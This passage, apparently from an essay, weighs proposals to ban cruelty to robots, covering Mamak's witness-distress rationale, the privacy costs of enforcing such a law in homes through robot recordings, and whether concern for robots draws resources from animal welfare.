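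Mamak's ban would not cover the engineer who kicked Spot, although that is one of the incidents he cites as a reason for having it. He bases the ban on the distress of witnesses, and the 2015 video of the kick distressed many people. But the kick took place among colleagues, and Mamak says his provision would not cover even violence shown on a big screen in a public square.

### Enforcement in private homes

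Cruelty to a dog at home is hard to detect, but neighbours hear the dog, vets see its injuries, and an inspector with a magistrate's warrant can enter the home and examine the dog. No vet would see the damage to a beaten robot. Neighbours who heard it yelp might well mistake it for a dog and report it, and an inspector could then waste a visit.

The best evidence would come from the robot itself, since many robot pets have cameras, microphones and an internet connection. To enforce a cruelty law, police could ask the manufacturer for the recordings, or legislators could require the company to report owners whose robots register repeated blows. Either way, a law motivated by concern for the owner's character would lead to surveillance inside his home. This would be much more intrusive than the spying between neighbours that worried the Texas court in 1858. Mamak's proposal avoids this problem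 by not covering private violence, and design limits avoid it by regulating only manufacturers.

### Whether concern for robots takes attention from animals

Some critics find it grotesque to discuss the rights of machines while farms and laboratories treat living animals as products. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) found 294 academic works on whether machines deserve moral consideration and reported that interest was rising quickly. They also mention an American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, whose name imitates that of Henry Bergh's society.

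Darling replies that robots could help animals. She hopes that people who notice they pity a plastic dinosaur but ignore a slug will find it harder to overlook how they treat creatures that really feel. She also denies that kindness is in short supply, saying that empathic people tend to be kind to robots, animals and humans alike. She cites a 2019 study by Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino, who found that Americans who favoured government health assistance were over 80 per cent more likely to support animal rights than those who opposed it, after allowing for political ideology.

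This is good evidence that people who care about one group often care about others. It doesn't involve robots, though, and people can hold any number of opinions, whereas legislators and inspectors have limited time. Nor does Darling cite anyone who came to treat animals better after growing fond of a machine. Someone who gets used to ignoring a robot's meaningless whimper may instead find it easier to ignore a dog's.

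How much animals would lose depends on the rule. A design standard, or a small fine for violence against robots in the street, would take little from them. A law against cruelty to robots at home would need investigators, and Vet Help Direct notes that British investigators already handle thousands of cases of animal cruelty and neglect every year.
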